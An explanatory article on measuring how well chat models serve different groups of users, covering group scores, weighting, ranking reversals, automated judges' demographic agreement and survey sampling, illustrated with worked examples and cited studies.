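# Measuring how well chat models serve different groups of users

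## How an average score can hide a badly served group

A chat model is a language model that answers people in conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. To evaluate one, testers put it through many conversations, score each by a fixed rule and average the scores. In some tests, the score depends on whether the model completed a task, such as exchanging an item for an online shop's customer; in others, it depends on which of two models a person liked better. Developers and buyers compare models by the average, and public leaderboards rank models by it.

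A success rate of 90% means that one conversation in ten went badly, but those failures may be spread evenly across users or fall almost entirely on one group. To find out, a tester computes a *group score*, the model's result on one outcome for the users in one group only. Reporting results by group, rather than only as one average, is called *disaggregated evaluation*.

### Users and groups in a test

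Some tests ask real people to compare models. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two models and votes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 of these votes, covering 53 models and about three months of 2025. Anyone can vote on Arena, so its users are self-selected. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, instead recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, on a topic they chose, and then picked a winner or declared a tie.

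In other tests, a second language model, called a *simulated user*, plays the customer. It must follow a *persona*, which is a written description of the customer's traits and needs. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) gives a simple example using shopping tasks from a benchmark called τ-Bench. To grade each task's difficulty, the researchers ran it five times with GPT-4o playing both the shop's assistant and the shopper. A task's success rate is the share of those five runs that succeeded, so it can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.

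A *majority group* makes up a large share of the users counted, and a *minority group* makes up a small share, whatever their shares of a country's population. For example, retired people may be numerous in a country and still be a minority group among the users of a coding assistant.

Users who want the same kind of answer form a *preference-defined group*, whatever their age or ethnicity. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a software developer who wants short, exact replies with code, and a creative writer who wants elaborate, imaginative ones. The model that scores best when their votes are averaged may be mediocre for both. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a leaderboard's single quality score can systematically misrepresent users who favour fundamentally different behaviour.

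A tester can also simulate a group by writing many personas that share a trait, but these personas can't be used to measure the group's size. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, October 2026), a survey of research, points out that a plausible persona is not equivalent to a sampled respondent, and that writing many different personas does not show how common each is among real people.

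### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose every user belongs to exactly one of *k* groups. Write *s*₁ for the score of the first group and *w*₁ for its share of all users, and so on up to *s*ₖ and *w*ₖ. The shares add up to 1, and the overall score is

overall score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

The shares act as weights. They are called *population weights* when a tester takes them to represent the whole user population. The formula works only if nobody belongs to two groups. Age bands meet this condition, but "women" and "people over 55" overlap, so adding them up this way would count women over 55 twice.

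Take a model, A, with three types of user.

| User type | Share of users | Success rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 90% | 92% | 82.8 points |
| Middle | 9% | 80% | 7.2 points |
| Smallest | 1% | 40% | 0.4 points |
| All users | 100% | | 90.4% |

Model A fails six times in ten for its smallest group, and its average is 90.4%.

In practice the weights are often nobody's decision. They follow from who took part and how much they typed. Jung and colleagues found that prompts about programming and software made up about 30% of the Arena data, which suggests that developers count for more there than they would among chatbot users at large. The votes that Petrova and colleagues' project has collected are uneven too. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) takes the votes on 15 of its models and splits them by ethnic group: the largest group cast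 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. An average over those raw votes would give the largest group a weight of about 62% and the smallest about 6%. (Petrova and colleagues do not average raw votes. They adjust their results to census figures.)

### Small weights

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 conversations with model A, 9,000 come from the largest group of users and 100 from the smallest. An update raises the largest group's success rate from 92% to 92.5%, which adds 45 successes, but lowers the smallest group's rate from 40% to zero, which removes 40. The total rises by five and the average goes from 90.4% to 90.45%, so a team that picks versions by their average would ship the update.

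In general, a group with weight *w* can move the average by at most *w* × 100 points, so nothing that happens to 1% of users can shift it by more than one point. At an average of 90.4%, failures make up 9.6% of all conversations, which is more than the middle group's entire 9%. From the average alone, a reader could not rule out that the model fails every user in that group, since a success rate of about 99.3% for everybody else would produce the same figure.

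*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. A test set has 90 items from group A and 10 from group B, and the system gets every item from A right and every item from B wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, yet the gap between the groups is 100 points, the largest possible. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare knowledge, describes a related pattern for facts rather than people, in which average performance improves as models grow but failures on rarely mentioned facts persist.

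### Errors that cancel

Many outcomes, such as reply length, can be too high or too low, so errors in one group can offset errors in another. Suppose half the users get replies 100 words longer than they want and the other half get replies 100 words shorter than they want. The average error is zero, even though every user gets a reply of the wrong length. Failures can't offset each other in a success rate, because each one lowers the average, if only slightly.

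Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the same problem for opinion matching, where a model should give each answer to a survey question as often as a real population does. In their example, two groups of equal size choose between two options. The first option is preferred by 80% of people in one group and 20% in the other, so the population as a whole splits evenly. The model reverses the groups, predicting 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its overall answer is still an even split, so the overall error is zero. Within each group, however, the error is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares). The example is hypothetical and shows only that this can happen. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that a model can match a country's answers to a national survey while making large errors for groups within the country,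 because those errors cancel out in the average.

A tester can keep positive and negative errors from cancelling out by averaging the absolute value of each group's error. In the example, this gives 0.6 instead of zero. A group with a small weight still has little effect on the average.

Votes between two models can cancel in the same way. If 45 of 50 Spanish speakers prefer one model and 45 of 50 Korean speakers prefer the other, the pooled result is 50 to 50, and the models look interchangeable. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in about 89,000 Arena comparisons in 116 languages. They count a vote as cancelled when another voter chose the opposite way between the same two models. Among votes with a clear winner, nearly two-thirds cancel according to the paper's abstract, but 72% according to its introduction.

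That figure alone is weak evidence of conflict between groups. If two models were equally good, voters with identical tastes would pick between them at random and most of their votes would cancel out, and Arena deliberately pairs models of similar rank. Separate rankings for each language give better evidence. When Moondra and colleagues fitted them, the models spread much further apart than in the global ranking, and further than in rankings fitted on random groups of votes. Rankings by type of task showed no such effect.

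### Rankings that reverse

A leaderboard ranks models by average score, and the model with the best average may not be the best for every group. Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another. Model P succeeds for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, which averages to 84%. Model Q succeeds for 85% and 75%, which averages to 83%. P ranks higher, even though the second group's success rate is 15 percentage points higher with Q.

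Real leaderboards show reversals of this sort. Petrova and colleagues compared 28 models and found that a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Moondra and colleagues report that when only Arena votes from one language family are counted, each of the top five models ranks, on average, between 5 and 14 places away from its global rank. Grok-4, one of those five, comes last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. The Arena data do not identify voters, so these are groups of votes by language, not groups of known people. The data also cannot show whether a model ranks low because tastes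 differ or because it writes worse Arabic. In either case, an Arabic speaker who picks a model from the global list could get one that serves them badly.

The apparent size of the disagreement depends a lot on the method. Gârbacea and colleagues ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. The correlation with the overall ranking (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) averaged 0.43 under Elo, a standard way of turning votes into ratings, and 0.04 under Bradley–Terry, another standard method. They consider this strong evidence that the overall ranking fails most individuals. But 20 models form 190 possible pairs, and each user had written only 59 different queries on average. Rankings built on so little data would differ from the overall one by chance alone, and the large gap between the two methods' results on the same votes suggests that chance plays a large part.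 By contrast, *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) found that overall rankings agreed closely between subgroups split by age, technical skill and other traits when 1,000 simulated personas rated 14 models that generate user interfaces. Most of the disagreement was about one quality, control, though individual models still moved by up to six places.

One model can even be better for *every* group and still have the lower average. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it happens only when the two models have different mixes of users. Suppose model R succeeds for 95% of experienced users and 70% of beginners, while model S succeeds for 93% and 65%. If half of R's users are beginners, its average is 82.5%. If only a tenth of S's users are beginners, its average is 90.2%, and S appears to lead by almost eight points.

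When two models serve the same groups of users in the same proportions, a model that scores higher in every group also scores higher on average. The average can reverse that ranking when people choose their own model and a company compares satisfaction from its usage logs. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) analyses this situation, in which something the logs do not record about the user, such as expertise or patience, influences both which model they pick and how well the conversation turns out. In its approach, a controlled experiment together with simulated outputs must first establish how good each model is. The logs can then only make that estimate more precise.

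### Fairness to the user and fairness to other people

A group score describes how well a model serves the people who use it, whereas much of the older research on algorithmic fairness concerns people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants or defendants awaiting sentence. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study that varied the user's name, calls fairness to users *first-person* and fairness to the people being judged *third-person*. A chatbot has a first-person problem if it writes weaker CVs for some groups of users, and a third-person problem if it marks some groups down when an employer has it rank CVs. A single chat can raise both. In the study's own example, a user named Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, and the reply affects both how well Lakisha is served and Emily's prospects. The study concentrates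 on the user because people may turn to a chatbot more often to write their own CV than to screen other people's, and because every chat has a user.

### Where disaggregated evaluation comes from

Reporting results separately for each group is older than chat models. According to Barocas and colleagues, the practice parallels the US rule that drug trials report results by race, gender and age, and researchers had applied it to face recognition since the early 2000s. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made it famous in AI by testing three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Overall accuracy ran from 87.9% to 93.7%, but error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In the same year, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed that developers routinely publish such breakdowns, both for single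 traits and for combinations of them. Combinations matter because a group's score is also an average and can hide differences within the group. One of the three programs had an error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned faces, but the rate was 0.7% for darker-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women.

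## Choosing the groups and the outcome to score

Before collecting data, a tester has to decide how to divide users into groups and what counts as a good result. Both decisions affect which users appear badly served, even when the model and the conversations stay the same.

### Demographic traits and their combinations

Testers usually start by grouping people by a trait such as age, gender, ethnicity or education. Readers understand these groups, censuses count them, and testers can recruit more members of a group if its score is too uncertain. But testers have to know each person's traits, which normally means asking. A low score for people over 55 also doesn't show the cause, since they may ask about harder topics, phrase their requests differently or want a different kind of reply.

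Crossing two traits can expose a failure that neither shows alone, as in the face-recognition tests, but the number of groups, or cells, multiplies with each trait added. Petrova and colleagues recruited Americans in three age bands, four ethnicities and three political affiliations, and treated these as ten separate groups. Crossing them would make 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cells. Adding two genders would raise that to 72, and adding three levels of education would raise it to 216. Even if a sample of 2,160 people were spread evenly, which real samples never are, it would put 60 people in each of the 36 cells but only 10 in each of the 216.

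Cells in real datasets are this small too. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,535 demographic combinations among the 17,172 people who rated one large set of texts for toxicity, an average of fewer than seven people per combination.

Wu and Bodhwani advise testers to report the size of every cell and to compare coarse and fine groupings on the same questions. Testers can improve estimates for small cells by using data from larger ones through partial pooling, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average, provided they state the assumptions. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend keeping questions on which the groups agree, because a test without them might reward a model for exaggerating differences between people.

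### Ways of interacting

A tester can also group users by how they use the model, such as whether they write one long request or many short messages, whether they write in a second language, and whether they want advice or facts. Testers can form these groups from transcripts alone, so users don't have to disclose their age or ethnicity. The results can be easier to act on too, because if a model fails people who reveal what they need bit by bit, its developers know which behaviour to work on.

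The model's mistakes can affect which group a user falls into. If a tester compares users who sent more than ten messages with everybody else, many in the first group may have kept writing because the first replies were wrong. A low score for that group would then show only that failed conversations run long. Testers can avoid this by forming the groups from each user's first message or from earlier conversations.

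Roles and online communities fall between traits and behaviour. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating them like demographic groups, because a role may reflect what a situation requires rather than a lasting preference. For example, a nurse may want exact doses at work but reassurance as a patient.

### Groups defined by preference

Grouping people by their preferences can separate those who share every trait but want opposite things. It requires a lot of data per person, because a few choices are weak evidence of a person's taste. In PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between replies, the median participant made only 19 comparisons.

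Partly for this reason, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, built artificial users. They first had eight strong models of the time reply to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts, then scored every reply with ten reward models. A reward model is trained on people's choices to predict how much they would like a reply. The ten had been trained in different ways, and their scores did not always agree.

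Each artificial user is a set of ten weights, which are at least zero and add up to 1. Write *u*₁ for the weight that a user gives to the first reward model and *r*₁ for the score that this reward model gives to a reply, and so on. The user's score for the reply is

user's score = *u*₁*r*₁ + *u*₂*r*₂ + … + *u*₁₀*r*₁₀

The user prefers whichever of the eight replies scores highest. The weights describe one person's taste and are unrelated to population weights. These users write no messages, unlike the simulated users in conversation tests.

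A smaller example with invented numbers has three reward models and two replies. Anna weights the models 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and Ben weights them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Reply B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Anna prefers A and Ben prefers B. Someone with equal weights would slightly prefer B, by 0.53 to 0.50. The sum makes sense only if the reward models score on similar scales, since one with a much wider range would dominate the sum whatever its weight.

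To create a population, Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate shares that add up to 1. A single setting, α, controls how much the users differ. With ten reward models, each weight averages 0.1 whatever α is, and its standard deviation is √(0.09 / (10α + 1)). At α = 0.05, the value used in the main experiments, that is about 0.24, so one or two reward models get most of the weight for most users. At α = 10 it would be 0.03, and everyone would want nearly the same thing. If α is too small, the users bunch around the ten original reward models, as Zollo and colleagues saw at α = 0.01.

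They compared these users with persona prompting, in which a tester describes a person to a model and asks which reply that person would like. They gave one reward model 500 descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection. A majority of the personas favoured the same reply on close to 90% of prompts, while a majority of the weighted users did so on only about half. At least five of the eight replies were somebody's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts among the weighted users, compared with about 30% among the personas.

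The majority figures are the better evidence because there were 1,000 weighted users and only 500 personas, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one member who prefers an unpopular reply. The comparison also tests how just one reward model responds to descriptions, so it may understate what a stronger model could do with them. Greater disagreement also doesn't mean that the disagreement is realistic.

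Zollo and colleagues did make one check against people. They put survey questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion polls, to the artificial users and compared the spread of answers with the public's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the users scored 0.839, above every language model in the original OpinionQA study. They also came closer than those models to 59 of 60 demographic groups. This supports the artificial users less than it seems to, because the same population was compared with every group, and a wide spread of answers tends to score well against any group that is itself divided. In the published results, OpenAI's small early model ada scored higher than its much more capable text-davinci-003 for nearly every group listed, which suggests that spread raises the score more than understanding does. Zollo and colleagues offer the artificial users for trying out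 methods that adapt a model to its user, and do not claim that they closely resemble people.

Later researchers have kept the method but questioned the reward models and synthetic users it relies on. *PAFO* (2026), which studies fairness between users, draws 100 users from the same kind of distribution over ten reward models. But reward models are not very good at predicting individual taste. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well they predict which of two replies suits a particular user. The best model was right 75.94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues more broadly that benchmarks built on synthetic users may introduce bias or overstate what systems can do.

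The method also describes individual users, not groups. A tester could group users by the reward model on which they have the largest weight, but such a group has no obvious name, and nobody can recruit more members for it. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking that groups found in preference data reappear when the data are resampled, that they predict answers to new questions, and that they improve on predictions made from simple traits alone. People should also confirm any label, such as "likes formal replies", before a tester relies on it.

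### Replies that nobody is offered

Another weakness of preference data, whether the choices are real or simulated, is that people can only choose among the replies they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of somebody who writes to a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both replies are secular, a religious user's vote records which one they found less bad.

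To see how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with replies written to express opposing values on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from security to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the English replies of 21 language models fell almost entirely at the secular, self-expressive end of both scales. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest-scoring model on both. The main analysis excludes every time a participant chose an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3, so the 41% does not measure how many people were content with what models normally write.

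When a model simply produced four replies to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. Asking it to write four replies with diverse values in one go raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used that technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and the median participant made 67. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies, so researchers can distinguish differences in taste from differences in what people asked.

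A close vote makes a group's score ambiguous. If neither reply suits a group, its members may split almost evenly between the two, and the group will look indifferent when it is badly served.

### Five outcomes that can disagree

After choosing the groups, the tester needs an outcome to score. Correctness is the share of answers that are right, and measuring it requires questions with known answers. Refusal is the share of requests that the model declines. This share is hard to interpret alone because refusing is sometimes the right response, so the groups should make comparable requests. Task completion is whether the job got done. Stated preference is what users say they like, through a rating or a vote. To score fulfilment of expressed needs, the tester lists everything the user asked for, including requests like "keep it short" or "explain it simply", and checks whether the model delivered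 it.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers questions about medicines and takes orders for repeat prescriptions. A tester examines 100 conversations with nurses and 100 with people writing in a second language. Each conversation contains one question and one order. All the numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Nurses | Second-language writers | Worse served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered, not refused | 70% | 98% | Nurses |
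| Correct, among answers given | 94% (66 of 70) | 86% (84 of 98) | Second-language writers |
| Correct, among all questions | 66% | 84% | Nurses |
| Order completed | 95% | 80% | Second-language writers |
| User said they were satisfied | 65% | 85% | Nurses |
| All expressed needs met | 62% | 45% | Second-language writers |

The chatbot often refuses the nurses' technical questions. It usually answers the second-language writers, but uses words that are too difficult even though they asked for simple ones. Which group is worse served depends on which outcome is scored. Even when that outcome is correctness, the result depends on whether refused questions are counted, because leaving them out removes most of the nurses' failures.

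Real users' verdicts also change with the question they are asked. Participants in Petrova and colleagues' project ranked xAI's Grok-3 second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Older people called a tie on task performance more often than younger ones (39% of comparisons against 32%), while all ages called ties about equally often on communication style. An age gap could therefore look larger or smaller depending on which quality the tester reports.

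Stated preference can fail to identify badly served people. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. If one group expects less than another, it may give good ratings to poor service. Expressed needs can also miss badly served people, because a user who never says that a reply was too difficult cannot be counted as having an unmet need. Where the budget allows, it makes sense to score at least one outcome that depends on the user's opinion and one that does not.

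### Safety as different people see it

Some outcomes, such as whether a reply is safe, are partly a matter of judgement, and people's judgements may differ by group. To measure this, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took 350 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited 123 Americans to rate the conversations, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups (three generations crossed with four ethnicities). The raters looked for harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political partisanship and breaches of a policy on polarising topics and endorsements.

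Most rating projects collect three to five ratings per conversation. Aroyo and colleagues had every rater judge all 350 conversations, so no group could appear stricter merely because it had been given worse ones. But the final groups were small and uneven. After the researchers discarded 19 raters for careless work, 104 remained, and 49 of them belonged to Generation Z.

The raters judged other people's conversations, so DICES does not measure how well a chatbot served the raters themselves. A tester can use it to check whether a safety score would change if another group did the scoring.

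In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used the dataset to test language models as raters. Their version had 112 raters, whom they divided into ten groups by race and gender. They counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater who flagged any of the five problems, and compared each model's verdict with the share of raters who had called it unsafe. GPT-4's verdicts correlated with that share at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater and 0.72 for the average of three randomly chosen raters.

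The disagreements between GPT-4 and the raters also followed a pattern. GPT-4 called 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of them the user had asked for medical, legal or other advice and received a harmless-looking reply. GPT-4 called another 21 conversations unsafe that most raters called safe, and 15 of those involved a biased statement that raters did not mind or a neutral response to a hateful remark. A tester who used GPT-4 to score safety would therefore report fewer problems for users who mostly want advice than these raters saw.

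The data from Movva and colleagues were not enough to determine whether GPT-4 agreed with some groups more than others. They shuffled the demographic labels thousands of times to see how much the correlations would vary by chance. All ten groups fell within the chance range, but the ranges were wide (0.44 to 0.64 for Latinas), so the test could have missed a real difference of some size. Individuals within a group often varied as much as the raters as a whole, so race and gender were poor predictors of how far GPT-4 would agree with a given person. When Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, its answers bore almost no relation to the real differences.

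### Automated judges and the people they agree with

Many large tests now use a language model, called an automated judge, to score the replies, because human raters are slow and expensive. If the judge makes more mistakes for some groups than others, it can distort the comparison between them. Suppose a chatbot fails 20% of the time for each of two groups, and the judge misses 10% of the failures in the first group and 30% in the second. The reported failure rates would be 18% and 14%, so the second group would seem better served.

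Testers usually check a judge by its agreement with human ratings, but that agreement depends on who does the rating. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one judge's scores for a set of summaries correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings and at 0.04 with those of crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks. A panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so a better judge would not have closed the gap. The experts' ratings differed between the systems that wrote the summaries, whereas the crowdworkers' ratings depended mainly on the article being summarised. Pooling the ratings can hide such differences. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that judges often appear to match or surpass humans on pooled labels when the human raters disagree.

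*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that a tester can run separately for each group. It takes three people's ratings of each conversation, replaces one at random with the judge's, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. Repeating this on many resamples of the data shows how uncertain the change is. The judge passes if the data rule out, at the 5% significance level, a rise in disagreement of 10% or more. On DICES, human agreement was only 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Disagreement was therefore 0.80, and a 10% rise would lower agreement to 0.12.

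Four judges passed the test on DICES when the human ratings came from the whole pool: Gemma-3-12B, Gemini-3.1 Pro, and two versions of GPT-5.6. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma-3-12B, by far the smallest of the four, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latino raters.

This is a good reason not to rely on the pooled result, but it does not prove that those judges agree less with Latino raters than with others. A judge fails when the data do not show it to be an acceptable substitute, which can happen because of uncertainty alone. Aroyo and colleagues had also found that Latino raters agreed with one another more than other racial groups did, so an outsider's rating could lower their agreement more. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, which DICES barely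 reaches.

Larger datasets give clearer evidence that models agree more with some groups than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 people who had rated how intimate, offensive or polite various texts were. For each text, it scored how closely the spread of a model's ratings matched a group's, from 0 to 1. The models came closest to White and college-educated raters. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average match was 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters, and almost the same for men and women. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) looked at content moderation across world regions. On three of its four datasets, models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On the fourth, the pattern varied by model.

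Occhipinti and colleagues tried telling the judge whose view to take by adding a demographic profile to the prompt. For instruction-trained models, the average effect was close to zero, with small gains for White raters and men and losses for others. When the models were asked to rate as a Black person would, their ratings moved further from Black raters' real judgements, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness.

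The models seem to have applied a general expectation that groups such as Black people and women take more offence, whether or not they do. Black raters found the texts more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the corresponding profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Larger models did no better, and Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that demographic prompting cannot replace recruiting raters from the groups concerned.

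## Recruiting real users and weighting their results

Once testers have chosen the groups and outcomes, they need people from each group to talk to the model. How they recruit these people determines what they can conclude about people who didn't take part.

### Three ways to find participants

In *probability sampling*, every user has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A company could draw 1,000 accounts at random from its full list of customers and invite their owners to a test. Because only chance decides who gets an invitation, the company can calculate how far the sample's score is likely to be from the score for all customers. But many people ignore such invitations, so the company knows each customer's chance of being invited but not their chance of taking part. If busy customers reply less often and also have worse conversations, the score will be too high.

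Outside researchers rarely have a list of a chatbot's users, so they often use *quota sampling*. They set a target for each group, such as 300 people over 55, and accept members of a paid panel until they reach it. The sample has the right mix of ages, but it may be unusual in other ways. People over 55 who do online studies for money are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age. Researchers can still calculate a margin of error, but it holds for the wider population only if panel members respond like people outside the panel with the same traits.

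*Self-selected volunteers* choose to take part in a test, usually on a public website. Recruiting them is cheap and can produce millions of votes, but more votes reduce only random error. Suppose that developers make up 60% of a site's volunteers but 20% of chatbot users. Model P wins 60% of its votes against model Q among developers and 45% among everyone else. P then gets 54% of the volunteers' votes but would get 48% among all users. With a million votes, the volunteers' figure would be accurate to within 0.1 percentage points for that group, but the wrong model would still come first. Such data show what the volunteers prefer and can reveal that some people have a problem, but not how common it is among all users.

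### Oversampling and weighting back

In the running example, a random sample of 900 of model A's users would include only about nine people from the smallest group. Testers can solve this by *oversampling*, which means deliberately recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would give.

Suppose model A has 100,000 users and the testers draw 300 at random from each group. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each group's success rate in the sample equals its true rate.

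| User type | All users | Recruited | Chance of selection | Users each participant represents | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 90,000 | 300 | 1 in 300 | 300 | 276 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 300 | 1 in 30 | 30 | 240 |
| Smallest | 1,000 | 300 | 3 in 10 | 3⅓ | 120 |

The raw average is 636 successes out of 900, or 70.7%. It is far too low as an estimate for all users, because the smallest group supplies a third of the sample and only 1% of the users. To correct it, the testers multiply each success by the number of users that the participant represents:

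(276 × 300 + 240 × 30 + 120 × 3⅓) / 100,000 = 90,400 / 100,000 = 90.4%

Testers who don't know each person's chance of selection can make the same correction if they know the groups' shares of the population. In this method, called *post-stratification*, they compute each group's score after collecting the data and weight it by the group's share. With shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, the weighted average is again 90.4%.

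The correction is accurate only if the shares are. If the smallest group were really 5% of users and the largest 86%, the average would be 88.3%. Weighting also can't fix a wrong group score. If the older people on a panel find chatbots easier to use than other older people do, giving them more weight makes their unusual experience count for more.

### The cost in precision

Oversampling gives a much more precise estimate for the smallest group, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. But it makes the overall average less precise, because 300 of the 900 people now account for 90% of it.

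A standard formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, expresses this loss as an *effective sample size*. That is the number of people in a simple random sample that would give about the same precision. If *w* is the number of users that a participant represents, then

effective sample size = (sum of all *w*)² / (sum of all *w*²)

The weights in the example add up to 100,000. The sum of their squares is 300 × 300² + 300 × 30² + 300 × (3⅓)², or about 27.27 million. Dividing 100,000² by this number gives 367. The weighted average from the 900 participants is therefore about as precise as an average from 367 people drawn at random. At a success rate of 90.4%, the margin of error is about 3.0 points, compared with 1.9 for a random sample of 900.

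Kish's formula slightly underestimates the effective sample size here because it doesn't account for the testers fixing the number of people from each group, which removes one source of chance variation. Calculating from the three groups' success rates gives an effective sample of 427 and a margin of error of 2.8 points. Either way, testers who care only about the average should recruit in proportion to the population, and those who want group scores should accept a less precise average.

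### HUMAINE's participants

Petrova and colleagues' rankings by age, ethnicity and politics come from HUMAINE, a project that uses quotas and weighting. Prolific, which recruits paid participants for online research, runs the project. In the original study, 23,404 people compared 28 models.

The quotas covered 22 *strata*, or groups with their own recruitment targets: six age bands (three in each country), eight ethnic groups and eight groups of political supporters. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the project's announcement, gives a target of about 1,000 people per stratum. Participants earned £9 an hour, and a typical session took 15 minutes. They typed each message once, and both models replied to it side by side. This kept the two conversations comparable, although a follow-up question prompted by one model's reply might not fit the conversation with the other. A monitoring program warned people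 who typed single words or pasted the same text repeatedly. It removed those who received three warnings, who made up less than 1.6% of the sample.

At the end, participants compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and safety. They also picked an overall winner. They could answer any of the five questions with a tie.

Each stratum had its own tournament, in which an algorithm favoured pairs of models when it was hard to predict which would win. A Hispanic Democrat aged 25 could enter three tournaments. Petrova and colleagues pooled all the votes for the analysis. The pooled groups can be unequal even if the strata have equal targets, because someone recruited as a Republican also counts towards an age group and an ethnic group. This helps explain how one ethnic group could cast ten times as many votes as another.

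### From votes to rankings

HUMAINE's statistical model starts from a number η (eta), which measures how strongly a particular participant is likely to favour model 1 over model 2. Zero means no preference. The chances of the three possible answers are

chance that model 1 wins = exp(η) / *Z*

chance of a tie = ν / *Z*

chance that model 2 wins = exp(−η) / *Z*

where *Z* = exp(η) + ν + exp(−η), so that the three add up to 1. The number ν (nu) sets how common ties are, and each of the five questions has its own. For two evenly matched models, the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν), so a ν of 0.22 gives about 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%. Participants' actual tie rates were 10% for the overall winner and 65% for trust and safety.

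The value of η depends on the two models and on the participant. Write θ₁ for the first model's general skill. For each demographic group, the model also has an adjustment, *u*₁, which is positive if the group likes it more than other groups do. The participant's three adjustments add up to

*d*₁ = *u*₁(age band) + *u*₁(ethnic group) + *u*₁(political group)

and the second model has a skill θ₂ and a total *d*₂ in the same way. Then

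η = (θ₁ − θ₂) + (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model 1 leads by 0.30 in general skill and ν is 0.22. A participant with no adjustments would have a 58% chance of choosing model 1, a 10% chance of calling a tie and a 32% chance of choosing model 2. For a participant over 55 whose adjustments favour model 2 by 0.40 in total, we divide 0.40 by √3 to get 0.23, so η falls from 0.30 to 0.07. This participant would have a 48% chance of choosing model 1 and a 42% chance of choosing model 2.

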